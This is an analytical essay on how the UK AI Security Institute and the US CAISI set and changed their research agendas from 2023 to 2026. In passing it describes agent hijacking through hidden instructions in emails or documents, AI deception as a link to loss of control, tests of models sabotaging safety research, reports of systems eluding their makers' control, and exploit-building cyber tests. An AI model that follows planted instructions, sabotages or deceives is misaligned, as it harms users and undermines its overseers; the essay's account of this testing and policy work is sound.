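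Accounts differ on how far the request went. Politico described a delay, while Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that the institute wouldn't get to test the new models, and named Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the latest releases. The companies had already launched those three on 22 September, so the institute could no longer test them before release. Mythos 5.1 was the more serious loss because Anthropic had never put it on general sale.

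The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and included Google DeepMind among the companies that could share models again. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) called the change a sign of a softer American position on international safety work. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access.

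The usual figure of 17 days is measured from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days from the launch, and longer if it includes the preceding weeks, when testing would normally have taken place.

The White House's stated reason had nothing to do with the institute's competence or the range of harms it studied. The narrow remit may have made matters worse, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start in repairing their own systems. Narayan said the British government had used frontier AI in two pilots to look for such flaws in its own systems and had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. A government would have little reason to worry if an ally were the first to learn of a harm such as biased careers advice from a chatbot.

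Keeping models from an ally also doesn't stop an enemy from stealing them. Geoffrey Irving, whom Butcher describes as a former chief scientist of the British institute, told The Guardian in October that AI companies' security wouldn't prevent a hostile country from doing so.

In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), Stan reports that Narayan was "very confident" that British testers would get the latest models. But Narayan also said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had reason to be careful because, as Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the Trump administration hadn't published its testing framework, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it barred companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information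 on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later withheld key documents from the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. This secrecy makes it hard for people who judge an agency by its procedures to decide whether to trust it.

### Moving beyond tests before release

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity in November 2026, concluded that the institute can no longer take its privileged access to models for granted. It also faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. Only legislation could give it a right to see models, and they propose instead that it do more work that doesn't depend on early access.

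Part of the proposal concerns *assurance*, which means checking AI systems for the people who buy or use them. The institute would help British firms become trusted providers, and would develop Inspect into a standard tool that makes such firms cheaper to start. It would also help the government decide what testing to require when it buys AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which approves testing and certification bodies, could then certify the firms that meet these requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, though it currently adds a little over £1 billion a year to the economy. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the industry would have to grow extremely fast to reach the estimate.

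They also want the institute to bet heavily on research into neglected problems, such as AI verification and how to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done. The institute would work with ARIA, the British agency that funds high-risk research. Because Britain isn't an AI superpower, they think the institute could be an honest broker between countries. That would appeal to governments that distrust both Washington and Beijing, although some of them may doubt the neutrality of a body that works closely with British intelligence and depends on American companies.

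Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the assurance work goes beyond the institute's current remit as a security research body and would need a deliberate political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. Running fewer tests before release would free some staff time, but the institute should spend it only where it can add something unique. It shouldn't become a research funder, for example, or lead the use of AI in public services.

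The same warning applies to any plan to add societal harms. Engineers who build fairness tests have less time to build cyber ranges, and an institute that did both badly would lose the reputation for skill on which its access depends. Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't discuss another risk of the assurance plan. Ministers originally kept the job of promoting AI out of the institute, and a body responsible for growing a British testing industry could find it awkward to report that the industry's tests are poor.

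The plan would make the institute less dependent on developers, but it wouldn't by itself regain the trust of the groups that protested in 2025. The plan still focuses on security and critical infrastructure, and it doesn't single out bias or emotional dependence. Government purchasing could still make it possible to study them. A benefits office that buys a fraud-detection model can require fairness testing in the contract, and it already holds the claimants' files.

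## Britain: whether a start in frontier risk narrowed or widened the agenda

Britain's AI Security Institute began with frontier risk and, in its first three years, expanded into political persuasion, emotional reliance on chatbots and the use of AI at work. It did far more work on cyberattacks, though, and none of the posts on its website is mainly about fairness. Testing a benefits office's model for fairness would be far from its original work. People who think that starting with frontier risk deprives research on other harms of resources can cite this record, as can people who think that it eventually funds that research.

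### Two arguments and a prediction

The case for narrowing has three premises.

1. An institute's money and staff are limited, and so is the attention of the ministers above it.
2. The first topic takes most of these before anybody inside the institute works on anything else.
3. When new money arrives, the people who work on the first topic are in the best position to claim it.

It follows that other harms get less study than an institute with a balanced start would have given them.

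The case for widening starts from what the first topic leaves behind.

1. The first topic pays for staff, software and contacts with AI companies.
2. Researchers on later topics can reuse some of these.
3. Without the first topic, the government would not have paid for them.

It follows that other harms get more study than they would have got if the institute had never existed.

Both conclusions can be true, because they compare the institute with different alternatives. In 2023 British ministers committed £100 million to what became a team to study frontier models. If they would have given as much to a body that gave discrimination equal weight, the narrow start meant less work on discrimination. If the only realistic alternative was no institute, the narrow start displaced nothing, and whatever the institute has since learned about persuasion is a gain. Nobody can know now what ministers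 would have funded, so this part of the dispute may never be settled, but the claim about reuse is easier to check.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new line of work needs ten people. The institute would have to fill only three posts if its existing tools could replace seven of them, but all ten if the tools could replace nobody. A manager with nine vacant posts could start three lines of three-post work but no ten-post work. Even with posts to spare, a manager who wants the most value per post would choose the ten-post work only if it seemed more than 10/3 times as valuable as the three-post work.

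If a line of work needs *n* people and existing tools can supply a share *r* of that effort, it requires *n*(1 − *r*) posts. For work that needs ten people, raising *r* from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the posts required from three to one. An institute that began by testing models for dangerous abilities will therefore probably expand into harms it can study with the same tools, whether or not those are the worst harms left. If ministers' wishes matter more than tools, it will probably expand into whichever harms ministers name.

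### Public worry and institute budgets

The narrowing argument is partly about attention, and the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of it on the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

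The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, they were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that frightening talk about the future distracts the public from bias or misinformation, at least in the short run.

The survey is weak evidence about budgets. A person can worry about biased hiring without worrying any less about bioweapons, but a research director who gives a post to a biologist can't also give it to a sociologist. A few ministers and officials also divide the money, and their attention may work differently from that of survey participants reading headlines.

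The public's worries about AI don't directly show what people think an institute should do. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, claimed that dropping bias from the institute's focus matched what the public expected of such a body. He offered no evidence in the letter, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants cared more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. He could still be right, since people who worry most about unfair treatment may expect a different office to deal with it.

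### From taskforce to security institute

The institute's predecessor began with a broader purpose than safety. The government announced it in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million and a brief to advise on opportunities as well as risks, according to Computer Weekly. That September, ministers told Parliament the money was for helping Britain adopt the next generation of safe AI.

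By then the taskforce's name and emphasis had both changed. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier. For example, it said a model that writes software well could make cyberattacks worse, and one that understands biology well could make biological threats worse. By 30 October the taskforce, which would become the AI Safety Institute, had tripled its research capacity and had 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI.

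So the team and its first subjects came before the institute's founding remit. Ministers published the remit three days later, and it was much broader than the partnerships. Anyone judging whether the institute has stayed true to its origins must therefore choose whether to compare it with its narrow early work or its broad written remit.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early tests: abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased reasoning, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. Ministers expected the institute to study some of these effects after AI systems were released, using records of AI use and incident reports, and expected the four areas to expand as the institute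 grew.

The same paper named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the bodies whose work the societal tests would build on. Fifteen months later, one of the institute's staff was among the public critics of the renaming.

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the taskforce and then the institute, said in the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit" and the priorities it had always had.

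That is a fair account of the early tests but not of the 2023 remit. Favero and colleagues observed that people inside an organisation argue over its past, as ministers did when they used the institute's early practice to justify discarding part of its early text. A minister who wanted more work on bias could equally have quoted the 2023 paper and complained that the institute had never done what it was set up to do.

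Kyle also said his department was supporting work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its AI assurance work. So ministers wanted the work on bias done outside the body with early access to new models.

Loss of control had a less obvious place in the new arrangement. The press release doesn't mention it, but in a letter ten days later Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He cited the international report led by Yoshua Bengio. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models, wherever they came from.

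In May 2025, less than three months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which sets out a wider list of six risk areas. Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems were easy to derive from what Kyle had said, but human influence and societal resilience were not.

The researchers working on human influence planned to study persuasion and deception, emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for people to notice. They also wanted to know whether people who ask AI for advice about health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. The societal resilience work, which the institute called a new activity for 2025, covered overreliance on AI, unreliable outputs that endanger health, labour market disruption, and instability caused by many AI agents interacting.

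Two parts of the agenda help explain how this work fitted into a security institute. The AI Security Institute said it gave priority to severe and widespread harms and threats to national security, to risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and to work that suits a government research body. "Severe and widespread" could cover much more than weapons. The institute also tied some of its societal work to its original concerns. In one experiment, a player tries to work out another player's gender through an online chat, and an AI system can play either part. The institute wanted to learn how well AI can deceive people, and described such behaviour as "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". It also planned to use its knowledge of persuasion to study how attackers trick staff into giving up passwords and other secrets.

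A security institute can more easily defend a study of persuasion if the study also helps to explain loss of control. That argument would be harder to make for a test of whether a model recommends lower salaries to women. The British case has elements of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, because researchers interpreted "serious risk" broadly, and of layering, because new teams joined the old ones without replacing them.

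The societal resilience team said it would focus on sectors with the greatest effect on people's lives, especially where people may encounter AI without being able to control or consent to it. A claimant whose benefits office uses a fraud-detection model is in that position. Yet the agenda doesn't list discrimination among the risks to study.

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had listed seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. These examples omit the team that recruits through the institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*. Earlier that year the institute was hiring for a new team to study how people could lose the ability to oversee, correct or shut down AI agents. It argued that researchers understood these risks much less well than cyber or biological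 ones.

The table puts the risks in each set of documents beside the institute's known work at about the same time.

| Documents | Risks named | Working agenda at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce reports, September and October 2023 | Cyberattacks and biological threats, as examples | Partnerships on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour |
| Founding remit, November 2023 | Cybercrime, chemical and biological misuse, disinformation, psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination, harm to democracy, weak safeguards, loss of control | Tests of cyber skills, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards; a study of whether people want human-like AI |
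| Renaming and Kyle's letter, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, risks from models themselves; bias and freedom of speech excluded | Existing tests, plus a new criminal misuse team |
| Research agenda, May 2025 | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence | Tests of self-replication and safeguards; studies of persuasion and of voters' use of chatbots |
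| Website and job advertisements, 2026 | Cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence, societal resilience | Many more cyber evaluations; studies of agents' tools, flattery and workplace productivity |

Bias is the only major risk in the 2023 remit that ministers later ruled out by name, and no row of the table lists work on it. The remit also covered manipulation and psychological harm. Kyle's announcement neither mentioned nor excluded them, and the institute went on to study both.

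### What the institute has published

These documents record intentions, and an institute can announce a research area without doing much in it. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* offers a rough check because it lists the institute's posts, most with a category and a date. The count here covers all 97 posts in the listing as of 25 November 2026 and uses the institute's own categories. Where the listing gives no date, the post is counted in the year its position implies.

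| Label | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 17 | 9 | 9 | 35 |
| Red Team | 0 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Engineering | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Human Influence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Control | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Safety Cases | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chem-Bio | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Analysis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Transparency | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No label in the text | 3 | 9 | 15 | 27 |
| All posts | 23 | 33 | 41 | 97 |

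"Organisation" mostly covers announcements and partnerships, although it includes the first test results from 2024. The Red Team attacks models and their safeguards to find weaknesses, and the control researchers study how to limit the damage from a system that misbehaves.

Five of the 70 labelled posts (7%) have the Human Influence label. This understates the societal work, because some of it has another label or none. A second count excludes Organisation posts and also counts as societal any post about the use or effects of AI across society. This adds an outline of the societal resilience programme, the productivity pilot and the analysis of agents' tools. By this count, 1 of 6 posts was societal in 2024, 3 of 24 in 2025 and 4 of 32 in 2026.

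The number of societal posts rose each year, but their share was one in eight in both 2025 and 2026. The agenda therefore looks wider when measured by number of posts and stable when measured by share. A stable share is also the average result of the urn with proportional reinforcement, but eight posts are far too few to tell whether the institute follows any such rule.

Cyber grew much faster. The word "cyber" occurs in the title or summary of 2 posts in 2024, 2 in 2025 and 12 in 2026, including 10 of the 15 unlabelled posts from that year. So the biggest change in the institute's published work since 2024 has been growth in one of its original subjects. This fits the third premise of the narrowing argument, but it also fits models' rapid improvement on the institute's own cyber tests.

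Posts are a poor measure of effort, because a two-page announcement counts as much as a year-long experiment. They probably also exaggerate the societal share, because the institute can publish an opinion study in full but can't do the same for much of its work on pathogens. It said in its research agenda that it would not describe its work on dual-use science in detail and couldn't publish all its methods and aims. Only two posts have the Chem-Bio label, both from October 2026, although the institute had been testing models' knowledge of chemistry and biology since its first months.

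In October 2024 the institute offered grants of up to £200,000 each for research on *systemic safety*, which is about making the institutions and infrastructure around AI more resilient. It announced 20 awards the following April, so the first round cost at most £4 million if every award kept to the limit. The Alignment Project announced its first 60 research projects in February 2026, by which time its total funding had reached £27 million. That is nearly seven times as much, but it includes contributions from the institute's partners, and a subject that attracts outside funders can grow without the institute taking anything from its other teams.

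### Persuasion, companionship and agents at work

Counting posts also doesn't measure the quality of the societal work. The largest study appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025, and the AI Security Institute described it in a post the same day. The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. They measured how far the models changed people's opinions, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

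How people trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or its knowledge of each user, the two factors many people had feared. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. A 51% increase would turn a 6-point shift in opinion on a 100-point scale into a shift of about 9 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, because persuasive models made many factual claims and more of those claims were wrong.

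This paper probably accounts for most of the roughly 80,000 participants in the Human Influence team's studies. It also fits the prediction about shared tools fairly well. The researchers had to run many models, give some of them extra training and score hundreds of thousands of answers, all of which the institute already did in its tests for dangerous abilities. They also needed a very large number of volunteers, which was new.

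The study of emotional use had much less in common with those tests. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes a survey of 2,028 people in Britain. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use involved general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than products sold as companions.

The 4% amounts to about 80 people in the sample. The survey measured how common this use is, not whether it does harm. The institute also looked at a two-million-plus-member Reddit community for users of AI companions. When the service went down, some members described symptoms like those of withdrawal, including anxiety, low mood and disturbed sleep. People who post during an outage are probably among the most attached users, so their messages can't show how common such reactions are.

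A polling company could have carried out this survey without access to unreleased models, so the institute's software and its agreements with developers contributed little. The decision to hire behavioural scientists mattered more, as perhaps did the attention that a government institute can attract when it publishes a result. Staff can therefore extend an institute's agenda to subjects for which its original tools are of little use.

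In the third study, from spring 2026, researchers at the institute collected 177,000 *agent tools*, which are software that lets an AI agent act outside the conversation, such as by editing a file or making a payment. They used these to work out which tasks people give to agents, and presented the analysis as a way to monitor agents over time. The method needs no volunteers or help from AI companies, and it covers far more kinds of work than interviews could.

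But a tool is only indirect evidence of what happens to people. The existence of a tool for rejecting job applications, for example, would not show how often employers used it or whom it rejected. The 2025 agenda included plans for interviews, case studies and field observations to fill this kind of gap. So far the best-known results on the wider use of AI come from this analysis and the productivity pilot, and both are closer to measuring what AI can do than to following the people it affects.

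The prediction about tools is therefore partly right. It fits the large investment in persuasion and the preference for measurement over fieldwork, but it doesn't explain the emotional-use survey. It is completely wrong about bias, because a name-swapping test of hiring advice would be one of the easiest additions to the institute's agenda, but ministers had excluded the subject.

The criminal misuse team supports the view that ministers' wishes matter too. Kyle announced the team, and its early method was to send models requests for help with crimes and have another model grade the answers, so the work suited both ministers' wishes and the institute's tools. Ministers had neither asked for work on persuasion in their February 2025 announcement nor forbidden it, and the institute expanded into it with the staff and methods it had. Ministers seem to have set the limits of the institute's work,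 while skills and tools influenced what it did within them. Four or five subjects at one institute can't establish this as a general rule.

### The letter to the prime minister

The founding concern with loss of control became a central issue in British politics again in November 2026. On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, a four-page letter about AI systems that help to build their successors. Burnham had them publish it the next day, as he spoke to a parliamentary committee.

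Their subject was *recursive self-improvement*. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which accompanied the letter, uses this term for the full automation of AI research. People still set the priorities and judge the results, while AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas. As the agents become more capable, they can build more of the next model, which may then be more capable still. The primer adds that progress could also slow down.

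Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that De Zoete and Burnikell thought AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain". They saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. They warned that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might arrive only after it had begun. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

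The letter could be read as a result of the founding remit. Ministers had already said in their November 2023 paper that the institute might track the ability to use AI to create more powerful AI. The institute followed this up several times. In 2024 it paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about automating their own work. In late 2025 it published the results of expert interviews about what still prevented AI from doing most mental work, and in April 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety.

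Between the remit and the letter, Britain changed its governing party, and the institute got a new name, new directors and apparently a new parent department. Its concern with self-improvement also survived these changes, so the first sponsor's wishes can no longer explain it. The remaining explanations are the danger itself and the lasting effects of the early hires and tests, since the institute had kept a team on autonomous AI throughout.

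Two more pieces of evidence appeared in 2026, both described in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). In May, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. In November, the non-profit METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. These estimates imply that without AI help, the company would have moved at about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

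Salvaggio is sceptical, and points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public. The company also removed the evidence that METR had found most useful, because it might have helped competitors. METR described its estimate as very uncertain. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but not to treat them as evidence of imprinting at the British institute, since METR has no British remit and was investigating the same question in the same month.

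The comparison with METR suggests that the letter came when it did because of new evidence, and that the institute's history meant it had people ready to write it. Frontier risk, the institute's founding concern, became more relevant in 2026, so the letter would make sense whether or not the founding remit had a lasting influence.

The institute's early choices may also have affected the letter. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the letter drew on the institute's figures for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, including the faster growth among the strongest recent models. The institute has measured cyber skills for years and can show a prime minister a steep rise, but it has no comparable series for emotional dependence. Officials can therefore show more easily that a harm is urgent if an institute started measuring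 it early.

A cyberattack the week before also helped. It hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, and Burnham told the committee that the attackers seemed to have used AI. According to the Straits Times, he said November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. After an attack like that, a government would probably pay attention to cyber risk whatever its AI institute had first studied.

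In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham responded by giving the institute more work on its original subjects. He proposed that countries agree on four principles: people should be able to control AI, developers should be open about its risks, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should do good and be kept from people who would misuse it. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and other governments will be able to use its expertise.

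The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It didn't say how much of this would go to the institute, or whether the sum included the £120 million that ministers announced in October. It also didn't set aside any of the money specifically for research on discrimination, emotional dependence or job losses.

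## The United States: what survives when a government rewrites the remit

Commerce Department officials have written three remits for the American institute since May 2024, all without a vote in Congress. They replaced the whole text, whereas British ministers removed two subjects from a long list. If a founding remit affects an agenda mainly because managers follow it, the original American text should have lost its influence in June 2025.

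### Three remits

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, published the first remit, a "strategic vision", on 21 May 2024. It covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, but most of it was about how to study risks. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, it started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. It was meant to fix problems such as the lack of standard measurements for frontier models.

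Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, replaced this remit with a list of six tasks on 3 June 2025. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

The third text, on the centre's page in late November 2026, has the same six tasks. NIST changed "AI" to "SI" throughout and replaced two references to its Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government has adopted the term, so the new name is weak evidence of any plans for the centre.

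| Subject | May 2024 | June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | National security, public safety, individual rights | National security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | As in 2025 |
| Testing | Better measurements and test methods for frontier models | Unclassified evaluations of American and foreign systems | As in 2025 |
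| Companies | Spread safety practices and support coordination | Be industry's main contact in government and make voluntary agreements | As in 2025 |
| Rival countries' AI | Not among the goals | Look for backdoors and foreign influence, and track international competition | As in 2025 |
| Other governments | Build a network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards | As in 2025 |
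| Colleagues at NIST | Build on NIST's earlier AI work | Work with the Information Technology Laboratory | Work with "NIST staff" |

In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the June 2025 change was displacement. The department removed individual rights and public safety from the remit and added competition with China. It kept the emphasis on measurement, the reliance on voluntary cooperation and the centre's place inside NIST. The 2026 revision hardly changed the rules.

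Lutnick's text also narrowed the catastrophic risks on the agenda. Its list of examples leaves out the radiological and nuclear threats that President Biden's 2023 order had included. Adding the word "demonstrable" was probably a bigger change. In 2025 a cautious manager could easily have taken it to exclude loss of control over AI, because nobody had shown that happening outside a test. By September 2026, according to ABC News, there were alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. The same word might now cover loss of control.

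### Whether anyone worked on individual rights

Removing individual rights from the institute's remit could change its work only if someone there had been working on them. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, agreed in a July 2024 interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), that it concentrated on the most advanced AI. She said existing regulators already had powers over the use of AI in lending or employment decisions, while her institute was studying the frontier models underlying those uses. So two months after the institute's strategic vision had promised to protect individual rights, its director was leaving two of the most familiar kinds of AI discrimination to other agencies.

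The institute had just published draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Kelly said it dealt with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and synthetic content showing events that never happened. Synthetic content was the closest the institute came to individual rights, since a fake video of someone committing a crime wrongs that person. But developers could reduce this harm by changing their models, which would not fix a bank's unfair lending policy.

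A consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organisations supported the institute. Kelly listed its new task forces as biosecurity, safeguards, and the adoption of NIST's framework for managing AI risks. That framework covers much more than weapons, so some members may have worked on fairness through it. The institute itself had only about a dozen staff, and there is no sign that it had a team, test or publication on discrimination.

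In March 2025, three months before the remit changed, WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the institute's research partners. According to the summary of that report in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST asked the scientists to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness, and deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* links the instructions to a January executive order, but says the scientists, rather than NIST, had to remove the terms.

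In both accounts, officials changed what they wanted from partners before they changed the public remit. The deletion also shows that the partnership documents had at least mentioned fairness, though a list of expected skills can't show whether anyone used them on a project.

The same instruction removed both "safety" and "fairness", but the institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities, which it could describe as national security work. It had no team working on fairness that it could rename in the same way. Having staff and tests therefore seems to have protected a subject better than being named in the remit, although the new administration was also much more interested in cyberattacks than in discrimination.

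The centre continued to study bias, but the focus became political. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended testing Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and the centre tested DeepSeek's models for this. The same tools could have tested whether a model recommends lower salaries to women, but the centre's instructions supported only the political test.

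### What continued and what began

A NIST briefing from March 2026, nine months after Lutnick's change, gives the best picture of the centre's working agenda. It lists evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and general tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics (NIST, 2026). The centre also chairs a task force on national security tests, whose members include the energy and defence departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. In 2024 Kelly described much the same arrangement, with the institute drawing on intelligence officials for cyber risks and on health and energy officials for biological ones.

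The voluntary agreements had survived too. They gave the centre access to models before and after release, and waived the companies' terms of service so that testers could try to break through safeguards. The consortium had grown slightly, to more than 290 organisations. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the department removed from its website, without explanation, a description of its newest agreements, with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios noted that people had expected the centre to turn from safety to acceleration, but it was still testing models.

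This continuity is weak evidence of imprinting, because the new text asked for tests of the same dangers. The first institute's working agenda may even have helped to shape the second remit, since officials writing a remit for an existing body could have looked at what it already did and kept the parts they liked. The overlap between Lutnick's examples and Kelly's account of the misuse guidance fits this explanation, but cyberattacks and biological weapons would be on almost any government's list of AI dangers.

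The institute published experiments on *agent hijacking* in January 2025, before the remit changed. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of its user's. The testers built a copy of a common office software suite and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. The centre later added a system that searches for effective attacks by trying many and varying the best.

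The centre now uses this equipment to compare American models with Chinese ones. This is an example of conversion, because researchers built the equipment to study a weakness in all agents, and under the new remit the centre also uses it to measure international competition. The work on standards is closer to layering. The centre asked the public how to secure AI agents, received about 400 submissions, and held a workshop on the tools that agents use. By March 2026 it was planning guidelines on agent security and on *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. American developers want to stop rivals from doing this with their models.

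The centre had also acquired the job of supporting the spread of AI through the American economy, a job that British ministers deliberately kept out of their institute. This was the centre's first listed focus. It was arranging discussions with people in healthcare, finance and education about what prevents them from adopting AI, and planned to collect examples of successful and unsuccessful adoption. A hospital that abandoned a diagnostic system because it missed disease in Black patients would be an example of unsuccessful adoption. The centre could therefore come across societal harms this way, but it would be looking for ways to remove obstacles to adoption.

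Research on AI's effects continued elsewhere in NIST. Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, a programme that already ran outside the first institute, was still part of the Information Technology Laboratory in March 2026. The centre's remit later stopped naming that laboratory. The change may just reflect an internal reorganisation, but it removed the only named link between the centre and the people who study AI in use. NIST was also due to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, as the Action Plan had recommended.

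### The halt on publication

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report and describes the halt as a pause while officials carried out an executive order President Trump had signed a week earlier. The order required the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

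Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let the centre keep working and, as far as possible, keep publishing. He argued that open results help other researchers and companies. He also praised the centre for showing how Chinese models compared with American ones and for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

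Budd was defending the centre on the basis of its 2025 remit, not its founding one. Lutnick had added work on Chinese models, which gave the centre a task that a senator from the president's party was willing to defend in public.

Three weeks after the letter, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the release date as 17 July. Yet in November the Associated Press article carried by ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why.

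These reports may describe a halt with an exception for Chinese models, since the Action Plan specifically recommended publishing evaluations of them where appropriate. GLM-5.2 was also *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download it, so the centre ran it on rented servers and didn't need Z.ai's permission or confidential information. Officials may instead have relaxed the halt after Budd's letter and tightened it again later, which would explain why questions from Congress started in August. The administration hasn't publicly explained what happened, but an exception for Chinese models would require officials to have changed their minds fewer times.

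The halt also covered less than the word "research" suggests. NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift uses the abbreviation "SI", so it must have come out after the September order. The centre could apparently still publish advice on testing models while withholding most of its own results.

Readers could learn something about the strongest American models even from CAISI's full report on a Chinese one, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), because it includes American models' scores for comparison. In one test, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

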